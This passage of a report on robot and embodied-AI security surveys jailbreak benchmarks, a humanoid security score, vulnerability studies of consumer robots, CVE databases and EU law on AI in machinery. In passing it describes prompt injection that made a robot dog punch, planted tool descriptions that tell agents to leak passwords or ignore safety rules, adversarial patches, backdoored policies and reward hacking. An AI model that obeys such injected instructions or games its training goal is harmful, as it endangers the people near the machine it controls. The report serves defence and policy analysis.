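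Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for a model that runs on the robot's own computer, is more specific about attacks. It lists new jailbreaking techniques for robots as a form of misuse. It recommends connecting the model to a reasoning model that judges whether an action is safe, and to controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. These safeguards resemble the plan checks and safety filters described earlier. The card only recommends them to whoever builds the robot, so a warehouse has to ask its supplier whether the arm has them.

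Where the model runs also affects which attacks matter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a successor that runs locally and is available only to selected testers. Its weights are stored on the robot, where an intruder with root access could copy or change them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which keeps the weights off the robot but makes the robot depend on a network connection.

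Google DeepMind's test results come from a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The July release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers robots that plan and navigate in uncertain surroundings, according to Infobae's *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026). The November release added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public set of 1,500 prompts that try to make a robot do something dangerous. UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8 per cent when the system includes Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general models, and 73.5 per cent for ER 2, but its wording doesn't make clear whether both figures come from the same test. If they do, and each prompt ran once, about 18 prompts succeeded against the new system and about 400 against ER 2.

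The improvement is large, but a fixed list of prompts is an easier test than a persistent attacker. RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak described earlier, often got an earlier ER model to accept harmful goals. Developers can also train on published prompts, which would raise later scores without making the model equally resistant to new ones. Other researchers can download the prompts but cannot yet run them on Gemini Robotics 2.5, which is not publicly available. A jailbreak score also does not show how the model responds to a printed patch, altered weights or an intruder on the server.

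### A security score for humanoid robots

Surve and colleagues tried to compare several makers' robots on a single scale. They screened 530 papers, kept 89, and found 39 attacks and 35 defences in them, which they sorted into seven layers of a humanoid robot.

| Layer | What it covers | Attacks | Defences | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Motors, power and hardware | 5 | 5 | Installing altered firmware |
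| Sensing and perception | Cameras, laser scanners and other sensors | 5 | 5 | A printed patch that hides people |
| Data processing | Fast control loops and sensor calculations | 4 | 4 | A crafted image that corrupts memory |
| Middleware | Messages between programs | 4 | 4 | Replaying old sensor messages |
| Decision-making | Planning and learned policies | 11 | 7 | A backdoor in a ready-made model |
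| Application | Task scripts, interfaces and updates | 5 | 5 | Changing a task script |
| Social interface | Speech, gestures and people's trust | 5 | 5 | Voice commands too high-pitched to hear |

Most of the AI-specific attacks are in the decision-making layer, the only layer with more attacks than defences. Much of the evidence comes from other machines, including cars, drones and factory arms, so it shows that a humanoid with similar parts could have the same weakness, not that anyone has attacked one. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had been no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

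They then calculated a score for each robot in four steps:

1. They gave each attack $i$ a severity $\omega_i$, its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both between 0 and 1.
2. They left out attacks that do not apply to the robot.
3. For each defence $j$, they estimated how well it can stop the attack, $\gamma_{ij}$, and how fully the robot implements it, $\mu_j$. Both are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
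4. They combined the defences into a coverage $\kappa_i$ for each attack and averaged the coverage, giving severe attacks more weight:

$$\kappa_i=1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\gamma_{ij}\,\mu_j\big),\qquad \text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_i\omega_i\,\kappa_i}{\sum_i\omega_i}$$

Suppose only two attacks apply to the packing arm. A misleading label has a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.6, so its severity is 0.30. An intrusion into the policy server has a likelihood of 0.2 and an impact of 1, so its severity is 0.20. If the defences cover 75 per cent of the first attack and 25 per cent of the second, the arm's average score, weighted by severity, is 55 per cent. This average doesn't show that the policy server is poorly protected, so Surve and colleagues also publish a score for each layer.

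| Robot | Score | Main weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, from Agility Robotics | 79.5% | Reward hacking, interference with the timing of control loops |
| Unitree G1 EDU | 48.9% | Unauthorised access to its interfaces, tampering while it runs, attacks on its models |
| Pepper, SoftBank's social robot | 39.9% | Replayed messages, denial of service, memory errors |

The scores come from public datasheets, official documentation and an assumed standard deployment, so a robot gets credit for what its maker documents. Unitree encrypted the G1's Bluetooth set-up but used the same keys in every robot. A datasheet could truthfully list that encryption, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

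Surve and colleagues rated the application layer as a relative strength of the G1 EDU. About a year later, Laflamme took over the same model through two of its application programs, the chat service and the script runner. Surve and colleagues had identified this type of problem, listing unauthorised interface access among the robot's weaknesses, but a buyer relying on their layer score would have looked elsewhere.

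The formula also treats defences as independent, so two defences that each stop half of all attempts count as 75 per cent coverage together. But if both are programs on the same computer, an intruder with root access can switch off both at once.

Surve and colleagues reran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the inputs by up to 25 per cent, and the scores changed by only about three or four points. Small errors in the estimates therefore tend to average out, but this test would not detect a documented defence that does not work.

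They warn against ranking robots with different abilities, because a simple robot can score well by lacking the parts an attacker would target. "Reward hacking", listed as a weakness of Digit, means that a robot has learned to satisfy a badly chosen training goal without doing its job, which is not an attack.

### Thirty-eight flaws in three consumer robots

Testing robots can uncover flaws that datasheets leave out. In *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, published in March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. They gave an AI agent only the name of each product. Human operators guided the agent's search for weaknesses and intervened when its tests reached the makers' cloud systems.

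| Robot | Flaws | Most serious physical risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | An attacker sends commands to any of the 267 robots connected to the maker's server | The team confirmed that it could send commands |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | A stranger within Bluetooth range reverses a motor setting while someone wears it | The team inferred the reversal from the code and did not test it |
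| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | A stranger within Bluetooth range switches off the suction while the robot is on a window | The team controlled the motors without logging in, but did not make a robot fall |

The main causes were missing logins, passwords shared across a fleet and unsigned updates, not errors in learned models. Using its own scores, the team rated 30 of the 38 flaws as high or critical severity. The work took about 7 hours, against an estimated 33 for human experts, but the team did not measure these times under controlled conditions.

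The team contacted all three makers before publishing. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports" from outside researchers.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request CVE numbers for any of the flaws. They argue that CVE entries mainly give researchers credit and do little to get products fixed, and that AI tools now find flaws faster than the system can process them. As evidence of the backlog, they cite VulnCheck's finding that the US National Vulnerability Database left 93.4 per cent of new entries unanalysed for months in 2024.

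The backlog is a real problem, but leaving out the CVE numbers makes it worse for owners. Someone who looks up the exoskeleton in a CVE database will not find these 12 flaws and may conclude that the device has none. The team's employer, Alias Robotics, also develops AI-based defences for robots, so it benefits if buyers think the existing system has failed.

### Two databases of robot flaws

Alias Robotics had tried to improve on CVE entries before. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) described a public list of robot vulnerabilities. Each entry in the CVE List contains an identification number, a short description and references, but not risk, impact or repairs. A post on the Open Robotics forum, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, gives this as the reason for a separate database, which would add severity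 ratings suited to robots and advice on reducing the danger.

In its launch announcement, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, Alias Robotics committed to a 90-day disclosure deadline for new flaws. But the company found most of the flaws it knew about while working for clients, and those stay confidential, according to the CVE Program's *Our CVE Story From Robot Security Research to Managing Robot Vulnerabilities* (2021). The public database therefore covered only some of the flaws the company knew about.

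Alias Robotics can also issue CVE numbers itself, and issued one for the MiR100, a mobile robot whose default login details let anyone on its network copy its indoor maps. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020), a page in a European alternative to the CVE system, shows that the company had issued no new entries in the previous 180 days.

A newer public database covers published weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened it on 2 December 2026. VicOne, a company that sells security for vehicles and robots, helped to build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

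| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: attack possible over a network, without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: possible serious effect on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required an attacker to touch the hardware. But fewer than a quarter of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1 per cent figure mostly describes other products. The 65.5 per cent figure is a better guide for a robot's owner. It is also based on a stricter test, which excludes attacks that need a password or a careless user.

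Records showed confirmed evidence of a fix for 90 per cent of flaws in AI software, but for only 49.8 per cent of flaws in robots. Part of the gap may come from how makers publish repairs. Developers of open-source AI software usually fix flaws in public, whereas a robot maker may send new firmware only to its customers. The 49.8 per cent is therefore a minimum for the share of robot flaws that have been fixed, but buyers have no way to confirm a repair for the other half.

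Modern Robotics & A.I. does not report how the group selected the records, and that selection could affect all these shares. If the group drew mainly on CVE entries, the database would include few weaknesses in learned models and would miss the 38 flaws in the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner.

The group's independence is also open to question. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the group describes its organisers as the researchers behind VicOne's robot laboratory, LAB R7. Outsiders can check the counts because the database is open. The safety ratings depend more on judgment, and the group stresses that they are its own analysis and do not come from proven attacks.

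### A patched arm and an unpatched robot dog

Two recent advisories show how much the information for owners can vary. One covers PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots' collaborative arms, and the other covers Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. The details come from TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* and from Modern Robotics & A.I.

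| | Universal Robots PolyScope 5 | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE numbers | CVE-2026-8153 | CVE-2026-12989, 12990 and 12991 |
| Affected versions | All before 5.25.1 | Controller app 5.5.0 |
| What the attacker needs | A network connection to the arm's Dashboard Server, if the operator has switched it on | A connection to the robot's internal Wi-Fi or local network |
| What the attacker gains | Full control of the arm's computer | Camera pictures, steering and the emergency stop, and the ability to shut out the real operator |
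| Fix | Version 5.25.1 | None reported |

Owners of a Universal Robots arm can check whether it is affected, install the new version, and keep the Dashboard Server switched off until they do. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw and reported it through the US agency CISA, which knew of no attacks when it published the details. Universal Robots says its arms should not be directly reachable from the internet, but this does not protect an arm from an infected computer on the same factory network.

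For the Vision 60, the Spanish agency INCIBE states that "no solution has been reported at this time". Ghost Robotics may have sent customers a fix privately, but an owner cannot tell from the advisory. Until a fix appears, the main protection is to keep strangers off the robot's networks. One of the three flaws lets an attacker stop the real operator from regaining control, so the operator also needs a way to stop the robot without the app.

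### What CVE entries and severity scores leave out

All four of these flaws are ordinary ones, in which software accepted commands it should have refused. An entry for them has clear contents because each flaw is present in some versions and a maker can remove it in the next. A learned model's weakness to crafted inputs has no such boundary, as a comparison with the patch attacks on OpenVLA shows:

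| Part of an entry | PolyScope flaw | Patch attacks on OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | PolyScope 5 | OpenVLA, the policies derived from it and, to a lesser degree, unrelated policies |
| Affected versions | All before 5.25.1 | Probably all, at different rates |
| How to confirm it | Check whether one crafted command runs | Compare failure rates with and without the patch over many runs |
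| Fix | Install 5.25.1 | Retraining cut failures from 97 to 78 per cent in one study |

A warehouse can mark the PolyScope flaw as closed once it has installed the update. There is no agreed failure rate at which the OpenVLA weakness would count as closed, and a new adversarial patch or camera position could raise the rate again.

VicOne can now assign CVE numbers, so its work may show whether the system can handle such cases. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers AI systems that control physical behaviour, including their perception and decision-making. VicOne first reproduces the problem, then reserves a number, works with the maker on a repair and publishes an advisory. This process suits a backdoored model, which the maker can withdraw and replace, but it works much less well when one label in three misleads a robot's control policy, because there may be no repair to coordinate.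 The disclosure policy also excludes products that their makers have officially retired, although a retired robot can stay in use for years.

The problem with CVSS is that its base score measures damage to a computer, so a changed web page and a changed motor command both count as a loss of integrity.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rated the lawnmower maker's publicly reachable database at 9.8 and the window-cleaning robot's open Bluetooth connection at 9.1. An attacker might use the Bluetooth connection to make the robot fall onto someone below. Both scores can be correct under the CVSS rules, but they are a poor guide to which flaw could injure someone.

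The base score leaves out facts that an assessor needs to judge physical harm, such as the robot's weight and speed, what it is holding, how close people come to it, and whether an emergency stop works independently of the hacked computer. Alias Robotics proposed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System that includes safety and the consequences for connected systems. CVSS 4.0 has an optional human safety rating, but VulnCheck did not fill it in for LeRobot.

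### Whether ordinary or AI-specific flaws matter more

Attackers already use ordinary flaws, which is the case for concentrating on them. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports results from decoy computers that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs to record attacks. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The targets included servers on which companies run their own models, a category that includes LeRobot's policy server.

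In 2026, half of AWS's new decoys received an attack aimed at AI software within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024. Almost half of the exploits used flaws published that year, which makes slow repairs like LeRobot's more dangerous. These figures count attempts on decoys, though, not successful break-ins or attacks on robots.

Finding such flaws has also become easier. IOActive (2026), a security company whose researcher Lucas Apa worked on the consumer-robot study, argues that hacking a robot no longer requires expertise in robotics, because AI tools supply it. An ordinary flaw also usually lets an attacker do more than an AI-specific one. Root access to a G1 opens up its cameras, motors and models, whereas a sticker may only make an arm drop a box.

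CVE entries rarely cover weaknesses in learned models, so a database built on them will contain mostly ordinary flaws even if AI-specific ones are common. Fixing ordinary flaws also leaves AI-specific weaknesses in place. For example, a robot arm with current software on an isolated network still reads every label that passes its camera, including any written to mislead it.

VicOne demonstrated prompt injection on a robot dog at a security conference in Taiwan in 2026. The dog, which ran a vision-language-action model, made a heart sign at a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer. When researchers held a conference flyer with large words about combat in front of the picture of the woman, the dog raised its fists and punched, according to the Taiwanese news site iThome (2026). Max Cheng, VicOne's chief executive, argues in a company press release that prompt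 injection in robots "can become a physical-action problem".

The demonstration shows that the attack can work without access to the robot's computer, but not how often it works. The robot dog had already learned to fight in response to pictures, and the attack depended on that ability.

For robots on sale today, ordinary security flaws are a more urgent problem than AI-specific ones. Researchers have used ordinary flaws to take complete control of commercial products, and owners can often remove these flaws with an update. Priorities can differ between sites. At a packing table where the network is isolated and the software is patched, but parcels arrive from thousands of strangers, a misleading label may be the easiest remaining attack.

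A single attack can also combine the two kinds of weakness. In August 2026, AWS saw an intruder try to load false tool descriptions onto a decoy server. The descriptions contained instructions for an AI agent to send out passwords or ignore its safety rules. The intruder got in through weak access control and aimed to mislead the model. AWS found no sign that any agent had used the descriptions.

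The damage such an attack could do in a factory depends on whether the AI can send commands to machinery, and many operators do not know whether theirs can. A 2026 survey of industrial sites by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 26 per cent of the AI systems in operation could write data or commands to control systems, and operators were unsure about another 26 per cent (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). The AI supplier, the cloud company and the equipment maker each know their own part, but none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

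In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends checks between the AI and the controller that reject values beyond the equipment's limits and cap how fast a value can change. Hoffman also wants a person to approve any change that affects safety.

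## European law on the security of AI in machinery

Three European laws require robot makers to secure their products and keep written evidence of it, though makers choose what to publish in a model card or a security advisory. The AI Act covers AI systems of all kinds, the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software or connect to a network. All three apply to any company that sells robots in the European Union, including Unitree.

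Only the AI Act names attacks on learned models. In July 2026, EU lawmakers decided that this part of the Act would not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching rules into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

### The attacks that the AI Act names

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, reproduces the fifth paragraph, Article 15(5). High-risk systems must withstand outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Makers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against five AI-specific problems:

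| Term in Article 15(5) | Meaning | Example for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the training data | One malicious recording per task, as in GoBA |
| Model poisoning | An attacker manipulates a ready-made component used in training | A backdoored policy that the maker then adapts, as in BadVLA |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An input designed to make the model err | A printed patch on a parcel |
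| Confidentiality attacks | The Act gives no definition, but the usual meaning is extracting information about the model or its data | Querying a policy to reconstruct its training data |
| Model flaws | The Act gives no definition | Possibly a planner's weakness to jailbreaks |

A forged note from a "safety officer" is harder to classify because the model reads it correctly. It probably counts as an adversarial example, since its author designed it to make the model do the wrong thing. A takeover of a policy server, as with LeRobot, falls under the general duty to resist attacks by outsiders.

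Article 15(5) requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks, but does not say how effective they must be. A manufacturer could list retraining on images containing adversarial patches, even though OpenVLA still failed most runs under attack after such retraining. An authority would then have to judge whether the measure was "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Technical standards are supposed to make such judgments easier, but the one for AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is still a draft.

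Article 15 also covers accidental failures. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises this requirement as resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs. Both can have similar effects on a robot. An ordinary second arm in the camera's view disrupted OpenVLA almost as badly as a crafted patch, and a maker that tested only against deliberate attacks would miss that failure.

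Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. The list includes the cybersecurity measures in place, the origin of the training data, and dated and signed test reports. It does not specifically require an attack success rate.

The file goes to the authorities, but Article 13 also requires makers to give buyers instructions that state the tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This may be the most useful of the duties for a warehouse that buys a robot arm, because few of the documents described so far give buyers such a figure.

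### Which AI systems in a robot are high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, an AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a safety component, or a regulated product in its own right. A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property.
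2. The law for that type of product requires an assessment by a third party.

One of the guidelines' examples is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and makes the robot slow down or stop. Such a system would probably meet the second condition too, because the Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to assess safety components that rely on machine learning to keep people safe and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". When such a system is built into a machine, a notified body must assess that system but not the whole machine.

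The packing arm's policy probably doesn't meet the second condition. It might count as a safety component because a wrong movement could hurt someone, but its job is to pack boxes, not to ensure a safety function. If a laser scanner and a conventional controller stop the arm when someone comes near, the arm may contain no high-risk AI, even though patches, notes and backdoors can mislead its policy. This classification follows the risk of injury but leaves out attacks that only make the arm misplace boxes.

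The term "self-evolving" is also unclear, because it could exclude a model that stops learning before the maker sells it. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that industry groups asked for a delay partly because nobody had settled what this category covers.

### How the July 2026 amendment works

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends the AI Act by moving machinery from one section of Annex I to the other. The annex lists EU product laws. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and lawmakers build its requirements into the sector's own rules.

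Machinery is now in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but its duties for those systems, including Article 15(5) and Annex IV, no longer apply to machinery directly.

The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council of member states. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

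- risk management, training data, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity (the section that contains Article 15)
- the maker's quality management system
- the logs that the system generates
- monitoring after sale
- reporting serious incidents

The amendment does not mention Annex IV here, but the documentation requirement it does include refers to that annex.

The list leaves out Article 26, which sets duties for companies that use high-risk systems. It requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at the workplace. The amendment does not require the Commission to carry this duty over, so a warehouse might not have to give this notice for AI in a robot arm, although other laws on consulting workers may still apply.

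For now, the authorities presume that a high-risk AI system in a machine meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI if it complies with a harmonised standard written for the AI Act. A standard is harmonised once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, so the presumption is of little use for security until the Commission does this for a finished standard. The presumption ends when standards or specifications on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation itself, which could be before or after August 2028.

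### What applies before August 2028

| Date | What starts to apply to robots |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 11 December 2027 | The other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation, if the Commission meets its deadline |

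Rule 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", is one of the Machinery Regulation's two rules on attacks. It requires makers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazardous situation. Makers must also identify the software and data that matter for safety, protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption, and design the machine to record evidence of interference with them. For example, the maker of a packing arm with a vision system that detects people would have to protect that system's weights. The rule does not cover a printed patch that fools the vision system, because the patch corrupts no software or data.

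Rule 1.2.1 more broadly requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. That could include a label that makes the arm swing at a worker, though the rule does not mention learned models. Machines with self-evolving control systems must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year and stay within their defined task and movement space. The movement limits and safety filters described earlier are ways to meet the requirement on task and movement space.

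Industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity rules to 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the rules are unclear, that the standards will arrive too late, and that two starting dates would make companies comply twice. According to IBF Solutions, the groups put the cost at more than €1 million per platform architecture, and up to €5 million extra for some manufacturers.

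The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that the old Directive already covered hazards from remote access, and that companies that had not prepared by then would not do so with more time.

The European Commission did not grant the delay, and the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), from April, record that it foresaw none. The July amendment also left the application date unchanged, and in August EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave it as 20 January 2027. At the April meeting, the European standards bodies were aiming to publish EN 50742, the standard for protection against corruption, in October 2026, which would leave makers about three months to apply it.

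The Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers to report when attackers exploit a vulnerability in a product and when a severe incident affects its security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines. If the arm's maker learns that an intruder has exploited its policy server, it has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

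The reporting duty also covers robots already on the market. However, Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that makers need not report a vulnerability found through good-faith research unless there is evidence that an attacker has used it. Laflamme's discovery of UniBLEed alone would therefore not have required a report. Open-source software stewards, which are organisations that support free software without selling it as a product, have no reporting duty until 11 December 2027. This later date may apply to LeRobot, depending on whether Hugging Face supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

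From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to assess cybersecurity risks, check the components they buy from others, provide security updates throughout a support period, and keep technical documentation that includes a software bill of materials. Fines reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

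### Documents for a robot sold in 2027 and in 2028

Suppose a company sells the packing arm to one warehouse in March 2027 and to another in September 2028. A learned vision system stops the arm when someone comes near, and a separate policy packs the boxes. The table assumes that the vision system counts as self-evolving and that the Commission's delegated acts apply on time.

| Document or duty | Sold in March 2027 | Sold in September 2028 |
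|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation file: risk assessment and protection against corruption | Yes | Yes |
| Notified body's certificate for the vision system | Yes | Yes |
| Record of measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and the other problems in Article 15(5) | No | Yes, for the vision system |
| Plan for monitoring the AI after sale, and reports of serious AI incidents | No | Yes, for the vision system |
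| Cyber Resilience Act file: cybersecurity risk assessment and bill of materials | No, unless the maker substantially modifies the arm | Yes, for the whole arm |
| Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Yes | Yes |

In March 2027, the arm's technical file has to show that a stranger cannot create a hazard by tampering with the arm. No rule requires the maker to mention adversarial patches or poisoned recordings by name. But when sensor data controls safety-related operations, the Machinery Regulation requires a description of the system's data, testing and limitations, so the file has to cover how the vision system was trained.

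A maker whose design is already certified under the old Directive can keep that certificate until it expires. According to the April minutes, the maker may then need only a supplementary certificate covering the new cybersecurity and AI requirements.

If the policy that packs the boxes is not high-risk, it gets no AI-specific file in either year. The Cyber Resilience Act could partly fill this gap in 2028, because its risk assessment covers the whole product. A careful assessor would include attacks that use a misleading label or a backdoored base model, but the Act does not list them.

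For other high-risk products, the amended AI Act lets a maker keep selling an unchanged model if it sold at least one unit before the duties began. If the Commission copies that rule for machinery, a robot arm model first sold in March 2027 could still be sold in September 2028 without the new AI documents, as long as its design stays the same. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such exception, because it goes by the date each individual robot reaches the market.

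If the maker sends the 2027 arm a software update with a new policy in 2028, the update might count as a substantial modification and bring in the full duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. An update that only fixes a security flaw would not normally count as one.

### The arguments for and against the change

Lawmakers made the change mainly because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped. A vision system that detects people in a robot cell would have been regulated as a high-risk system under the AI Act and as a safety component under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer will now, in principle, need one conformity assessment covering both the AI and the machine. A rule written for machines can also fit their hazards better, for instance by linking a misleading input to stopping distances.

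The duplication may have been smaller than this suggests, because the AI Act already let makers add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission wrote that these provisions let companies comply with both laws "within a single compliance framework". Industry's published cost figures also concern a different overlap, between the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, which the amendment left in place.

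Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated products and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for industry's position. The final deal exempted only machinery, one of twelve sectors. Caroli argues that exempting all twelve would have led to inconsistent rules and overloaded the bodies that write standards.

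In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues that the change leaves machines without AI-specific safeguards for two years, and that standards cannot fill the gap because they only explain how to meet requirements already in the law. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise one of the driver's colleagues. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure.

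The amendment that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the high-risk duties for all regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 15(5) would therefore not have applied to robots until August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A, so the move did not cause the gap before then.

The Machinery Regulation also covers more than ETUC suggests. Its rules on self-evolving systems, which could apply to the forklift, require an independent assessment and a record of safety-related decisions. But makers keep those records to show the authorities that a machine complies, so a driver or safety representative might never see them. The Regulation also has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data, which matter most for detecting poisoning.

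ETUC's stronger point is about the period after August 2028, when the AI Act's duties would have started automatically under Section A. Now they depend on the Commission writing its delegated acts well and on time, and either the Parliament or the Council can block an act within two months, or four if they extend the period. If an act were blocked, nothing in the AI Act would fill the gap. The amendment requires "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, so critics would have grounds to challenge a weak text, but this does not guarantee a particular level of security.

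ETUC also fears that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component. The July amendment did not exclude ETUC's forklift example, because the brake's purpose is to prevent harm. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that AI systems whose failure could endanger health or safety also still count as safety components.

### Robot standards from ISO and China

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers cybersecurity as far as it affects a robot's safety. For the packing arm, that means asking whether an intruder could cause a dangerous movement or disable a protective stop. The standard has no test for how often a patch misleads a policy. China's GB/T 45502-2025 instead sets general information security requirements for service robots, such as those that work in hotels or homes, so it is a closer match for a G1 that greets visitors.

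Both standards are voluntary. In Chinese standards, "GB/T" marks a recommended standard and "GB" alone a mandatory one. ISO 10218 could gain legal weight in Europe if the Commission publishes the reference to its European version under the Machinery Regulation, because makers who followed it would then have a presumption of conformity. In April 2026, the Commission was reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards for this purpose and planned to attach restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A maker could therefore follow such a standard fully and still have to prove the security of its robot's AI in another way. Following the Chinese standard gives no presumption of conformity in Europe, so Unitree would have to show separately that a G1 sold there meets European law.

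## The draft European security standard applied to a warehouse robot

Article 15(5) of the AI Act names five AI-specific problems, but the Act does not specify how well a maker's measures against them must work. A draft technical standard, prEN 18282, should supply that detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026. The public extract, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes the standard's aim as helping makers meet Article 15(5).

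The full text costs at least €149.80, according to the German standards institute's sales page, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026). Anyone can read the contents list, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions for free. These pages show which steps a maker has to take and in what order, but not the detailed requirements under each heading.

### Status in December 2026

The consultation began on 7 May, and German readers could comment until 15 July. The draft's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but this forecast is unreliable because the same entry lists the consultation as due in August 2025, more than eight months before it began.

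CEN and CENELEC also missed two deadlines in 2025 for the full set of standards on high-risk AI, according to the 21 October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By the time of that update, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from 2 December, describes the quality management standard as the first for the AI Act to be referenced in the EU's Official Journal. A robot maker that follows prEN 18282 today therefore gains no presumption that it meets the law.

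The draft, prEN 18282, could still become a standard with few changes. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary shortcut for AI standards that lets them skip the final vote after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If they use it for prEN 18282, a gap that a robot maker pointed out in July 2026 could remain in the first edition.

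On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to be more transparent about the development of EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A maker that wants a finished standard now can use EN 304 223 from ETSI, another European standards body. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), its 13 principles cover a system from secure design to the end of its life. They apply to any AI system that uses deep neural networks, and they address data poisoning and instructions hidden in a model's input.

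### From circumstances to documents

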